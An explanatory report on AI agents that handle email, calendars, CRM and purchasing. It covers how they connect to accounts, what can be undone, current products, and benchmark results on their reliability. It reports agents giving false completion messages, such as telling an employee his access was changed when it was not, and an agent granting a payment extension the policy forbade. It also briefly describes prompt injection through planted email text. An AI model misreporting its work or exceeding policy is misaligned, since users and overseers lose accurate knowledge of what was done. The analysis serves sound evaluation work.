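# AI agents for scheduling, sales outreach and purchasing: what they do reliably and where they fail

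## What is a business agent and how does it act for someone?

A business agent is an AI system that does office work through the accounts of a person or a company. It reads and sends email, schedules meetings, buys things, and updates the customer relationship management (CRM) database, where a company records its customers, leads and deals. It is built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

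Office automation is much older than language models. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on a system that operates computers, traces such automation back to scripts and rules for specific, repetitive tasks. A script follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance. An agent gets a goal in plain language and chooses its steps as it works, so it can take on requests that no programmer foresaw, but nobody can list in advance everything it might do with a user's account.

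### From language model to agent

A language model on its own only produces text, so it cannot open a calendar. To make an agent, developers put the model in a loop with software that can. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

A tool is an operation that the surrounding software will carry out on request, such as searching a mailbox or creating an event. According to *UItron* (2025), developers list the names of the available tools in the prompt (the text that the model receives), and the model selects the one that best fits what the user wants. It does this by writing a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and a value for each field. The software executes the call and appends the result to the text. The model then rereads all the text and either writes another call or ends the loop with a closing message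 to the user.

Willison's *Building effective agents* quotes advice from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, that an agent should get "ground truth" from its environment at each step. In practice, ground truth means the results of the agent's tool calls, which are its only evidence of how far it has got. The advice also mentions pauses for human feedback and a cap on the number of rounds. Without a cap, an agent that keeps getting the same error might keep trying.

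Everything the agent reads goes into one running text, so a stranger's email sits alongside the user's instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, in which the agent wrongly treats planted text as an instruction.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a manager types "find a time with these three people and book a room", and names Priya, Tom and Maria.

The request leaves out how long the meeting should last, which week it belongs in and whose time zone counts. The agent can ask for these details or guess them. If it does neither, the software may fill them in without notifying the user. Google Cloud's *Extend the assistant with actions* lists the fields of a calendar event for one of Google's assistants: attendees, title, start time, duration, time zone and description. If left empty, the duration defaults to 30 minutes and the time zone to the user's own. A start time copied from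 a Singapore colleague's email would then be hours off, with no error message.

Next the agent has to find addresses for the three first names, usually by searching the contacts. If there are two Marias, it may choose the wrong one. This mistake is hard to catch because every later step can still work with the wrong person's address.

Then it checks the calendars. Google gives developers a single query that returns the free and busy times of a set of calendars. In March 2026 Google extended a Gmail scheduling feature to groups. Gemini proposes times that suit the user and any colleagues whose calendars the user can see, according to the announcement reproduced in Devicebase's *Use Help me schedule in Gmail* (2026). If Tom works at another firm, the user probably can't see his calendar. An agent that treats missing data as free time could offer a slot when Tom is in a board meeting. The agent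 should instead write to Tom and wait for his reply, so a task that would have taken seconds takes days, and the agent has to resume it later.

The agent can make reasoning errors when it chooses the slot, such as converting a time zone incorrectly or picking a time when everybody is free but it is seven in the morning for Priya. It also needs to check that the room is the right size, in the right building and free at that time, and somebody else may take the room before the agent books it.

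Creating the event is the first step that other people notice, because the assistant that Google Cloud describes emails the attendees as soon as the event exists. Suppose the agent forgot the room and goes back to add it. Google's calendar interface includes a room in the attendee list, much like a guest, and Google warns developers that a list sent in a partial update replaces the old one. If the agent sends a list containing only the room, it removes Priya, Tom and Maria from the meeting, and the software reports success because the call was valid.

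Finally, the agent writes its closing message. If the room booking has been declined in the meantime and the agent answers "all set", the message is a false completion, meaning that it reports a task as done when the required change was not made. Reading the event back before answering would reveal the declined booking, but not that the agent had chosen the wrong Maria.

A careful user can fill several of these gaps in the request. OpenAI's *Plugins and skills* gives an example that asks ChatGPT to find the latest email about a project, check the calendar and suggest a 30-minute kickoff before Friday, then draft the title, attendees, time and agenda and show everything before creating the event. This request states the duration and deadline, and it lets the manager check the guest list while the event is still a draft.

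Very little of this was available until recently. In April 2025, Google (2025) listed finding a time with other people, adding guests and managing meeting rooms among the things Gemini could not yet do from the Gmail side panel. Those tasks make up nearly all of a request to schedule a meeting.

### Structured connections and screen control

In the walk-through, the agent reached the calendar through an API (application programming interface), a set of operations that an application offers to other programs. Anthropic calls this kind of link a connector, and OpenAI calls it a plugin. Many of these links follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to outside services.

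The other way is for the agent to use the application as a person would. *ASIL* (2026), which argues against making this the default, describes how the agent interprets the picture on the screen, locates the controls, and emits clicks, keystrokes and drags. The loop is the same as before, but each call is now an action such as a click, and the result is a new screenshot. Some systems read a structured tree of the screen's elements instead of the image. Booking the room takes one call through an API but might take a dozen steps this way.

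Screen control has one very large advantage, which is reach. A supplier's ordering portal or an old booking system may have no API and no MCP connection, and then, as *Surfer 2* points out, the screen is the only way in. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) divides the merits along these lines, crediting APIs with reliability and efficiency and screens with broad compatibility. (It also describes a middle route, typed commands, which matters more to programmers than to a sales team.)

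In September 2025 that paper listed low completion rates as a weakness of screen agents, which now looks out of date. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) gave the same model the same tasks through a screen and through an API and found that it did about equally well, with the screen ahead in two of four competitions. The tasks came from those competitions, so results may differ for office software, and the paper acknowledges that the two methods may still differ in efficiency. But doubt about whether agents can use a screen is no longer a good reason to prefer an API.

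The better reason for using structured calls is that other software can check them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that an API takes precise arguments, while a screen makes both the state of the application and the agent's intent harder to validate. A program can log a request to invite four named addresses at a stated hour, compare it with a rule and stop it. A click at a point on a screen gives the program almost nothing to check. The survey recommends structured calls where they are adequate and the screen as the fallback.

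According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may use a connected app instead of the browser when the app can do the task directly, and OpenAI advises users to prefer connected apps too. OpenAI also notes that some websites block automated browsers, even when the same page opens normally for a person. Improving the model will not remove this limit.

### Logins, tokens and scopes

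To connect a mailbox, the user follows a link from the agent's product to the mail provider's login page, signs in, and sees a list of what the product would be allowed to do. If the user agrees, the provider issues a token, a string of characters that the agent's software attaches to every later request to the provider. The token replaces the password in these requests, so the agent's maker never needs the password, and the user can cancel the token without changing the password.

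A token carries a permission scope, which defines what data an agent may read and what actions it may take in the account. Google offers Gmail scopes of varying breadth and tells developers to choose the narrowest scope that meets their needs.

| Gmail scope | What it permits |
|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | See labels and headers, but no message text |
| gmail.readonly | Read messages and settings |
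| gmail.send | Send mail on the user's behalf |
| gmail.compose | Manage drafts and send mail |
| gmail.modify | Read, write and send mail, without permanent deletion |
| Full access | All of the above, and permanent deletion that skips the trash |

Reading, drafting and sending email require very different levels of trust in an agent. Reading changes nothing in the account, although what the agent has read can appear in what it writes later. Drafting changes something only the user sees, while sending puts a message in front of another person. Gmail's permission scopes do not fully separate these actions, because no scope on Google's list lets a program write drafts without also letting it send them.

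Microsoft's *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared* permission lets a program create, read, update and delete mail but not send it. A firm that uses Outlook can therefore give an agent a token that doesn't allow sending. A firm that uses Gmail and wants an agent only to write drafts has to rely on the agent's maker to prevent it from sending them.

Anthropic lets the owners of a company account set each action of a connector to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and gives the example of an agent that may search and summarise email but not send it. According to OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ*, ChatGPT requests gmail.modify and a scope for calendar events, and administrators can switch individual actions off. These settings are useful, but they are a weaker guarantee than a narrow token, because the broader token could still be used to send mail if the product's settings didn't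 block it.

An agent connected in this way can normally access only what its user can. Claude, for instance, inherits each person's permissions, so the manager's agent cannot open a file that the manager cannot open. One exception, Anthropic notes, is a custom connector with a shared credential, which can access whatever that credential can. Another is Microsoft's separate class of permission for programs that run in the background with no user signed in. An administrator consents to these permissions in advance.

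An agent that controls the screen mostly bypasses permission scopes. In a signed-in browser, it can in principle do whatever the person could do on that site, including paying. The makers add their own protections. OpenAI, for example, has the user type the password into a secure form that the model does not see, but the session stays open for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it.

### What can be undone

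A mistake that may otherwise lose a customer is only a nuisance if the user can reverse it in a minute. Much office software lets users undo mistakes. Deleted Google Calendar events stay in the trash for about 30 days, according to GRCC's *Retracting/Deleting an Event in Google Calendar* (2019), a college help page. Gmail also has a trash, and Google lets only software with the widest scope in the table bypass it.

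Often, only part of an action can be undone. Google offers an Undo button for changes to the calendar but warns, in *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps*, that an email to the event's guests stays sent. If an agent moves a meeting by mistake, the manager can restore the calendar, but three other people have already received an email, and the correction sends them a second one. Developers cannot rely on switching notifications off to prevent such emails. Chromium's copy of Google's calendar reference includes a warning, about an older setting for deleted events, that some emails might still be sent.

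Purchases are harder to classify because whether an order can be reversed depends on the seller's terms. A changed field in a CRM is easy to restore if the system keeps the old value and somebody notices in time, but people are less likely to notice when an agent works on a schedule. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* cautions that a user who is offline may be unable to stop an unintended action.

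### Products in late 2026

Four large makers sell agents of this kind. All four combine structured connections with some form of approval step, where the agent waits for a person to confirm.

Google has two versions of such an agent. Since September 2026, users can ask Gemini in Gmail, Chat or Docs to find open times, schedule meetings and send email, and Gemini shows a preview card for the user to confirm before it acts (Google, *Create content, schedule events, and coordinate tasks across Workspace*, 2026). Gemini Spark, announced on 19 May (Android Authority, *Google announces Gemini Spark to quietly run your digital life for you*, 2026), takes on longer and recurring tasks. It can suggest meeting times when everyone is available and work in the user's own Chrome browser or a remote one. Google still calls Spark experimental and does not offer it in the European Economic Area, Switzerland,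 Nigeria or the United Kingdom.

Microsoft released Copilot Cowork worldwide on 16 June 2026. It works across Outlook, Teams and Office files, and Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) also lists a plugin for Dynamics 365 Sales, the company's CRM. Browsing through Edge was still in preview at release. Cowork stays off until an administrator enables it. At release it ran on Anthropic's models, so a buyer comparing Cowork with Claude may be comparing connections and controls more than models.

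OpenAI's product is ChatGPT Work, which replaced the earlier ChatGPT agent. The launch announcement of 9 July, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), describes plugins for email, calendars and CRMs; tasks that run on a schedule or when an event occurs; and control of the user's own desktop applications. The cloud browser handles websites where no plugin is adequate.

Anthropic's Claude can search, draft, send and forward mail, find times when all attendees are free, and create or delete calendar events through the connectors described in *Use Google Workspace connectors*. By default, Claude asks before each action it takes on the user's behalf. In Auto mode, it goes ahead without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

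## How is reliability measured, and how reliable are agents on routine business requests?

One correctly booked meeting shows that an agent can do the job, but not how often it will. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can succeed one time and fail the next. Researchers therefore give an agent the same task many times and count the successes. Different ways of counting can rank the same models in different orders.

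### Three ways to count success

Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of completing a particular task on any one attempt, and each attempt starts afresh.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula for one task | With p = 0.9 and k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | A single attempt succeeds | p | 90% |
| pass@k | At least one of k attempts succeeds | 1 − (1 − p)^k | 99.999% |
| pass^k | All k attempts succeed | p^k | 59% |

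A benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) reports the average of these values over its tasks.

Programmers use pass@k because they can generate several versions of a program, test them and keep one that works. A company that handles refunds can't do this, because it has to get every customer's refund right the first time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to agent testing for this reason.

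Nobody can observe *p* directly, so researchers estimate the measures from *n* attempts, of which *c* succeeded:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The second formula gives the share of possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 54%. Only one pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 96%.

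A large gap between pass@1 and pass@k means that the model can find a solution but often doesn't. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model can do after training, so the gap doesn't show that more training would close it.

### What counts as a success

In τ-bench, the agent works as a customer service representative for an online shop or an airline. It has a written policy and tools that read and change a database. Another language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent can't see. For example, one customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but if she can't do both, she wants whichever saves her more money.

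When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct outcome for that task. It also searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed, such as an amount of money. The agent can ask its questions in any order and still pass, and the grade doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the conversation.

In the first results, GPT-4o, then among the best models, completed only about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks, and its pass^8 in retail was only about 25%.

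A state check can pass an agent that behaved badly. In an example from Yao and colleagues, an agent makes a return without first getting the customer's confirmation, which breaks the policy but leaves the database correct. According to OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page, which tracks scores on the airline part of a successor to τ-bench, the correct outcome in some tasks is to refuse the request and leave the database unchanged, so an agent that refused every request would pass them. The search for required facts can also fail a good answer. In OpenRouter's example, an agent writes "$23,552.50" when the program is looking for "23553".

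Some requirements, such as not disclosing confidential information, can't be checked by looking at a database. Researchers often have a second model read the conversation and grade it instead. This method is flexible, but the second model also makes mistakes. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 checked whether simulated customers had made things up, and debated the cases on which they disagreed. Two people then reviewed 120 of the verdicts. They confirmed all 60 of the messages that the models had cleared, but only about half of the 60 that the models had flagged. The two people agreed with each other 95% of the time, so the question was not too vague to answer consistently. Grading an agent's work is a somewhat different task, but a grader with this rate of false alarms would fail a lot of good work.

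### Twenty attempts at 507 tasks

Li and colleagues, from Microsoft and four universities, built Thinkingbox-Bench to measure how consistently agents handle ordinary business requests. Its 507 tasks come from five fictional companies: 98 from an online retailer, 104 from a hotel booking firm, 100 from a car insurer, 104 from a bank's internal IT desk and 101 from a consulting firm's IT and HR desk. An agent might have to refund part of an order, add a driver to a policy or give an employee access to an application. Tasks require four to nine actions on average, depending on the company.

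Each of 18 models attempted every task 20 times, or 10,140 attempts per model. The software restored the original records before each attempt. To pass, the agent had to make every required change and no others. In 30 of the tasks, a second model also graded the agent's final message.

The table gives pass@1 for four of the models. Kimi-K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it.

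| Model | Retail | Insurance | Hotel booking | Bank IT | Consulting | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.7% | 65.8% | 50.0% | 70.6% | 66.2% | 66.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.3% | 62.7% | 68.1% | 65.3% | 54.6% | 65.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.7% | 46.6% | 55.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 82.2% | 50.8% | 61.8% | 41.4% | 51.6% | 57.4% |

The difference between the overall scores of Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 is not statistically significant, but GPT-5.4 scores 18 points higher on hotel bookings and Opus 5 scores almost 12 points higher on consulting. Kimi-K3 has the best retail score of any model but completes only two in five of the bank's requests. A firm that picks a model by its overall score could easily get the wrong one for the department that will use it.

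The 14 models that Li and colleagues had not trained further averaged 58.8% in retail, the easiest domain, and 33.2% in insurance, the hardest. The researchers suggest that models may know standard shopping procedures better.

Scores on programming tests are an even worse guide. OpenAI's older o3-pro scored only 3 points below GPT-5.4 on a set of short coding problems, but 46 points below it on Thinkingbox-Bench.

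The absolute scores could be somewhat higher with other settings. Li and colleagues ran the models at medium reasoning effort where available, generally capped each response at 4,096 tokens (word fragments), and counted technical errors as failures.

### How the attempts failed

Li and colleagues used fixed rules to sort the failed attempts into four types. On average across 14 models, the agent did not recover from a tool error or failed lookup in 79.9% of failures. It made a wrong change in 10.3%, left the customer's request unresolved in 7.0%, and looked up information but never made the required change in 2.9%. For Opus 5, the first type accounted for 96.4% of failures.

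In one of these attempts, a bank employee who had just been promoted asked for write access to an internal application that he could only read. The agent requested it, and the software returned an error because he already had read access. The agent should have revoked the old access, granted the new one and recorded the change in a ticket. Instead it told him that it had updated his access. The employee would have found out that it hadn't only when he next tried to edit something.

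The 79.9% probably overstates how often tool errors are the cause. Under the rules, each attempt gets a single label and tool errors take priority, so an attempt with both a failed lookup and a misread policy counts only as a tool error.

An agent can make a wrong change without triggering an error. A customer of the car insurer asked for more time to pay. The agent looked up her history, which showed two payment arrangements in the past year, the maximum for her type of account. It then granted a third. Every tool call worked, and the agent mentioned in its closing message that she now had three. Wrong changes made up 30% of the failures in insurance and less than 4% in hotel booking.

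Most failures are hard to spot from the conversation. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had used a tool that changes records and finished with an ordinary closing message. In 67%, the last tool result also contained no errors. An employee who reads only the agent's last message would probably miss most of these failures.

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* reports the same problem in other office tasks. In one analysis of older models, false completions made up 72% of failures for a Claude Opus model, 84% for GPT-5.4 and 91% for a Gemini model.

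### Failures cluster in particular tasks

Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its attempts. If every task had that same chance, the probability of 20 successes in a row would be

$$0.665^{20} \approx 0.0003$$

or about 0.03%. Opus 5 would then be unlikely to pass even one of the 507 tasks 20 times out of 20. In fact it did so on 241 of them, or 47.5%. Equal chances would also make 20 failures in a row on the same task all but impossible, and Opus 5 failed 106 tasks that way.

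| Model | pass@1 | Tasks passed 20 times | Passed 1–19 times | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Opus 5 works every time on almost half the tasks and never on a fifth of them, so describing it as an agent that works two times out of three would be misleading. The tasks it never passes account for 62% of all its failures. Kimi-K3 is more erratic. It sometimes passes and sometimes fails on four in five tasks, and the tasks it never passes account for only 14% of its failures.

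Li and colleagues report a pass^20 of 17.6% for Kimi-K3, although it passed all 20 runs on only 68 of the 507 tasks (13.4%). Their figure is higher because they raise each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task that passed 19 times still adds to the score. The 47.5% for Opus 5 matches the strict count, so the table compares the two models more fairly than the published percentages do.

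GPT-5.4 scores seven points higher than GPT-6 Astra on pass@1, but GPT-6 Astra succeeds every time on almost twice as many tasks. GPT-6 Astra is the better choice for work that nobody will check, if the firm can identify the tasks on which it never fails.

Other repeated tests also show successes clustering on certain tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports results for 87 tasks, each run five times. Of these, 24 passed at least once and 12 passed every time. On average, 19.3% of runs succeeded, so if every task had been equally likely to pass, almost none would have passed all five runs.

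Twenty successes in a row do not prove that an agent will always succeed at a task. An agent that succeeds 86% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row.

### Choosing tasks and retrying failures

Because an agent's successes and failures cluster by task, a firm can learn a good deal about which kinds of request to hand over by trying each a few times. The counts for Opus 5 imply that another attempt at the same task succeeds at least 88% of the time after one success, and at most 24% of the time after one failure.

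However, the 20 attempts all concern the same customer with the same records, and only the wording of the conversation changes. A firm never gets exactly the same refund request twice, and Thinkingbox-Bench doesn't measure whether an agent that always handles one refund correctly will also handle a different one correctly. The trial should therefore use different examples of each kind of request, including awkward ones, and somebody should check the records afterwards instead of the agent's messages.

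Retries can greatly increase the share of tasks an agent solves at least once. For Kimi-K3, that share rises from 57.4% with one attempt per task to 93.9% with 20. Opus 5 gains much less, from 66.5% to 79.1%, because so many of its failures are on tasks it never passes.

In a live account, however, somebody first has to notice that the attempt failed, and most failures look like successes. Thinkingbox restores the records before each new attempt, but in a company's real database the agent's changes remain. Of the failed attempts that Li and colleagues examined, 43% left at least one unintended extra change. A second try at a refund could pay the customer twice. Retrying is sensible when software can check the result and the first attempt either changed nothing or can be fully undone.

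If a model keeps failing a task, a different one may do better. Opus 5 never solved 106 of the tasks, while Kimi-K3 left only 31 unsolved after 20 attempts, so Kimi-K3 solved at least 75 of those 106. Opus 5 may have misread the policy the same way each time, in which case running it again would not help.

Consistency also affects what a model is worth. Li and colleagues estimate that a successful attempt costs $0.13 with GPT-5.4, $0.29 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.48 with Opus 5. Opus 5 has almost the same pass@1 as GPT-5.4, but its extra consistency could easily justify the additional $0.35, because having a person find and repair one wrong booking will usually cost far more.

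### Results with the newest models

Li and colleagues did not test Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the current leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Zapier, which sells workflow automation, has tested both on AutomationBench, its own set of more than 600 private office tasks in simulated applications.

In one of Zapier's examples, a salesperson asks the agent to mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. The sales database contains three companies with similar names, and a spreadsheet lists an old exchange rate above the current one. The agent has to find the email that contains the rule about which team to notify, and it cannot ask questions. To pass, it must update the right deal, send two emails with the correct amount and customer tier, and send nothing to three other teams.

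In early December 2026, these were the best scores under strict grading, where one missed requirement fails the whole task:

| Department | Best model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Gemini 4 Neon | 68.0% |
| Operations | Gemini 4 Neon, tied with Gemini 4 Carbon | 68.0% |
| Finance | Gemini 4 Neon | 65.0% |
| Sales | Gemini 4 Neon | 59.0% |
| Support | Gemini 4 Carbon | 46.0% |
| HR | GPT-6.2 Astra | 43.3% |

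Fable 5.2 was not among the top two in any department. But these scores are far higher than those in *AutomationBench*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, where the best models completed less than 10% of the tasks.

The research firm Artificial Analysis runs the same private tasks but gives credit for partly finished work, as long as the agent does nothing forbidden. The best score rose from 48.6% for Claude Fable 5 in July (Artificial Analysis, 2026) to 79.3% for Gemini 4 Neon in late November (Artificial Analysis, *AutomationBench-AA*). Gemini 4 Neon completes 94% of the objectives if forbidden actions are ignored, but scores about 60% under strict scoring. Buyers should ask which kind of score a vendor is quoting, since the strict score is the most relevant for unsupervised work.

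Zapier does not publish pass^k. It notes that a model's overall score usually varies by less than 1% between runs, but a stable overall score can hide inconsistency on individual tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* found that many individual results changed on a second run, but the average barely moved because the improvements and declines cancelled out. It is therefore still unknown how consistent Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are when given the same business request repeatedly.

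The best agents score much higher on one successor of τ-bench than on another. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, OpenRouter's top score on 20 November 2026 was 80.0%, by the older GPT-5.1, and the next 28 entries were within about four points of it. The closeness of these scores may be partly due to the test itself. *J-tau* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Japanese, notes that τ-bench still contains some tasks that are impossible or have more than one right answer. On a harder set, in which the agent must search a bank's large collection of documents, the best score is 51.3%, by Qwen3.8 Max, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*.

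### How closely the tests resemble real work

The simulated customers are easier to deal with than many real ones. In Thinkingbox-Bench, they are instructed to be focused, clear and patient, and they never change their minds or misremember an order number. They answer only what the agent asks, which makes it harder for the agent to get information, but a real customer might get annoyed and leave.

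Simulated customers also make errors that people wouldn't. OpenRouter has seen them end a conversation before the agent has finished and reveal their own hidden instructions. In the audit by Li and colleagues, the two checking models flagged 6.3% of customers' messages as containing invented or contradictory claims. Human reviewers rejected enough of these flags that the true rate may be closer to half that. Still, an invented detail can make an agent fail when it did nothing wrong.

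Two studies have compared simulated users with real people on τ-bench tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated users behave differently from real people across 165 tasks, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people. Changing the simulator also changes the scores, as OpenRouter notes, so τ²-bench results from different publishers are rarely comparable.

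Newer benchmarks make the customers more demanding. In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the customer has to carry out some of the steps, as in a real call to technical support. τ-Trait adds impatient customers, according to *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026). *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) adds emotional customers in ten domains.

The written policies in Thinkingbox-Bench are probably less realistic than its customers. The benchmark gives each company a single operating manual of between 945 and 3,684 words and excludes any task for which the policy allowed conflicting outcomes. Few firms have rules this tidy. In many offices, staff handle late refunds the way the last manager decided, and two experienced employees might handle the same complaint differently without either being wrong.

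The manuals can also require steps that a sensible person might not think of. In one attempt, a customer asked for the status of her ticket about a missing package. The agent found the ticket and told her the status, and she thanked it. The attempt failed because the agent did not put the ticket on hold during the carrier's investigation, as the policy required. A firm with that rule would want it followed, but the customer got what she asked for, so this failure is less worrying than granting a forbidden extension.

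The companies' databases are also tiny. The insurer's has 72 rows in total, and the consulting firm's, the largest, has 231. An agent searching for a customer named Maria will rarely find two, while a real CRM may have hundreds. But Li and colleagues based the tasks on confidential cases from real companies, so the requests are more realistic than invented ones. They do not present the 507 tasks as a representative sample of office work, and a score of 66.5% does not predict what share of a particular firm's requests an agent would complete.

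## Can agents manage email and schedule meetings?

Agents are fairly good at simple mailbox chores, such as creating folders and filing messages. They do much worse at calendar work and at requests that involve three or four kinds of record. Most of the detailed evidence comes from two benchmarks published in 2026, one on email and one on scheduling. The email benchmark has flaws that make its scores hard to trust as reported.

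### A mailbox from 2001

*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated mailbox belonging to Vince Kaminski, the real head of research at the energy company Enron, on a Monday in October 2001. Microsoft researchers invented its 65 messages, 15 calendar events, 15 contacts and 10 to-do items. The agents had 46 tools and up to 15 rounds of tool calls for each of 206 tasks.

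The researchers ran eight model configurations in May 2026, with one attempt per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, passing 69 tasks (33.5%), and GPT-5 did worst, passing 20.9%. Sonnet failed the other tasks even though 99.7% of its 1,170 tool calls in this mailbox ran without an error, because a valid call can fetch the wrong messages or do only part of the job. On Thinkingbox-Bench, by contrast, most failed attempts involved a tool error or failed lookup that the agent never recovered from.

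Results varied enormously with the kind of task:

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folders | 9 | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| Mail filters | 10 | 80.0% | 40.0% |
| Writing messages | 15 | 73.3% | 60.0% |
| Cleaning up the inbox | 9 | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| Reading messages | 39 | 35.9% | 25.6% |
| Changing the calendar | 12 | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| Reading the calendar | 12 | 8.3% | 25.0% |

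Most of these groups are small. Sonnet passed eight of nine folder tasks and two of twelve calendar-change tasks.

Success rates also fell as tasks involved more kinds of record, such as messages, events and contacts. Sonnet passed 37.7% of tasks with one kind, 34.0% with two, 16.7% with three and 14.3% with four. GPT-5.4 with reasoning fell from 34.4% with one kind to zero with four. Only seven tasks involved four kinds, and the groups differ in other ways, so these figures don't show how much adding one more kind of record would by itself lower success.

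Two of Sonnet's attempts show how a pass differs from a failure. In the first, the user wanted a "Projects" folder with three subfolders, each holding the emails that mentioned one project. In five rounds, Sonnet created the main folder, used that folder's identifier to create the subfolders, searched for each project name and moved the matching emails.

The second request was to sort the inbox into three folders, moving automated messages first, then important ones, then the remaining unread ones. Sonnet made the folders and moved the first two groups. Then it listed the messages again, created the same three folders a second time, and was still listing messages when it ran out of rounds. The attempt passed all six automatic checks because the folders existed and enough messages had moved. A second language model, which graded the attempt against a written description of the task, failed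 it.

### How much the email scores mean

EmailBench's design may partly explain the repeated work in Sonnet's second attempt. If an agent moves a message and then looks at the mailbox again, the message still appears in its old place. The software records changes for grading but doesn't show them to the agent, so an agent that checks its work could conclude that it had failed.

The calendar has a worse fault. The software drops fractions of an hour, so a meeting from 9:00 to 9:30 starts and ends at 9:00. As a result, four of the 15 events have no duration, but some of the grading instructions expect the intended times. An agent that reads the calendar as it stands could be marked wrong. The calendar scores are probably too low because of this, though nobody has measured by how much.

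Some tasks were impossible or nearly impossible. After the runs, Singh and colleagues checked whether the agents had the tools and data each task required, and found that 54 tasks failed the check. Nineteen involved project boards, for which the agents had no tools, and 30 specified a user other than Kaminski. Excluding the 54 tasks lowered Sonnet's pass rate, to 28.3% on the remaining 152, because it had passed 48.1% of those excluded.

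An agent shouldn't pass almost half of the tasks for which it lacks the tools or the data, and the grading may be part of the explanation. The language model was the only grader for 43% of the removed tasks, compared with 13% of the others. It received only the first 200 characters of each tool result, so it may have accepted answers that merely sounded right. Some automatic checks were too strict. One was supposed to look for any percentage but instead looked for the search pattern itself as literal text, so it rejected an answer containing "100.0%", though that answer was also wrong for other reasons. Oddly, Sonnet passed only 11.8% of the tasks labelled basic but 42.1% of those labelled intermediate.

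The models tested are also old, and rising scores on Zapier's AutomationBench suggest that the current leading models would do better. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 each failed 71 of the email tasks without making any tool call, so those failures are little evidence of how well they would handle a mailbox when they do use the tools.

So 33.5% is a poor estimate of how often an agent will handle an email request correctly today. The gap between how often tool calls run and how often tasks get done is more believable, because it is probably too wide for grading errors alone to explain. A vendor's log of successful tool calls therefore doesn't show that the agent finished the work.

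### Scheduling as a constraint problem

Choosing a meeting time is a small optimisation problem. Each participant's calendar rules out some times and attaches a cost to others. Let $c_i(s)$ be the disruption to participant $i$ if the meeting takes place at time $s$. It is zero if the person is free, higher if they have to move something, and infinite if they can't. The best time is the one that minimises

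$$\sum_i c_i(s)$$

A program that can see every calendar can find a meeting time instantly. The task becomes hard when each calendar is private and several assistants have to find a time by talking to each other. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Stanford University, tests language-model agents on this version of the task.

Suppose Priya, Tom and Maria each have an agent, and that moving an existing commitment costs between 1 (trivial) and 3 (very disruptive):

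| Time | Priya | Tom | Maria | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Free (0) | Client call (3) | Free (0) | 3 |
| 10:00 | Free (0) | Cannot move | Free (0) | Impossible |
| 11:00 | Expense report (1) | Free (0) | Free (0) | 1 |
| 14:00 | Team review (2) | Free (0) | Training (2) | 4 |

Priya's agent proposes 9:00 because she is free then. Maria's and Tom's agents agree, and Tom's agent moves his client call. All three calendars now show the meeting at 9:00, so the booking would pass a validity check. But a meeting at 11:00 would have disrupted only Priya's expense report. The 9:00 booking has a disruption score of 3, and the score could have been 1, so the excess is 2.

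The excess also falls unevenly. Compared with the best solution, Tom is 3 points worse off, Priya is 1 point better off and Maria is unaffected. No agent did anything obviously wrong. They stopped at the first meeting time everybody could accept, and Tom's agent never mentioned what accepting it would involve.

### Five agents with private calendars

In each CalBench game, five agents each manage a calendar with 16 time slots and must schedule five meetings, which arrive one at a time. Each meeting has three participants. The agents exchange messages, and then each participant's agent separately enters the meeting in its own calendar. The meeting counts only if all three choose the same slot and any earlier meetings still match across calendars. Every game has a solution, and a conventional solver finds the optimal one for comparison.

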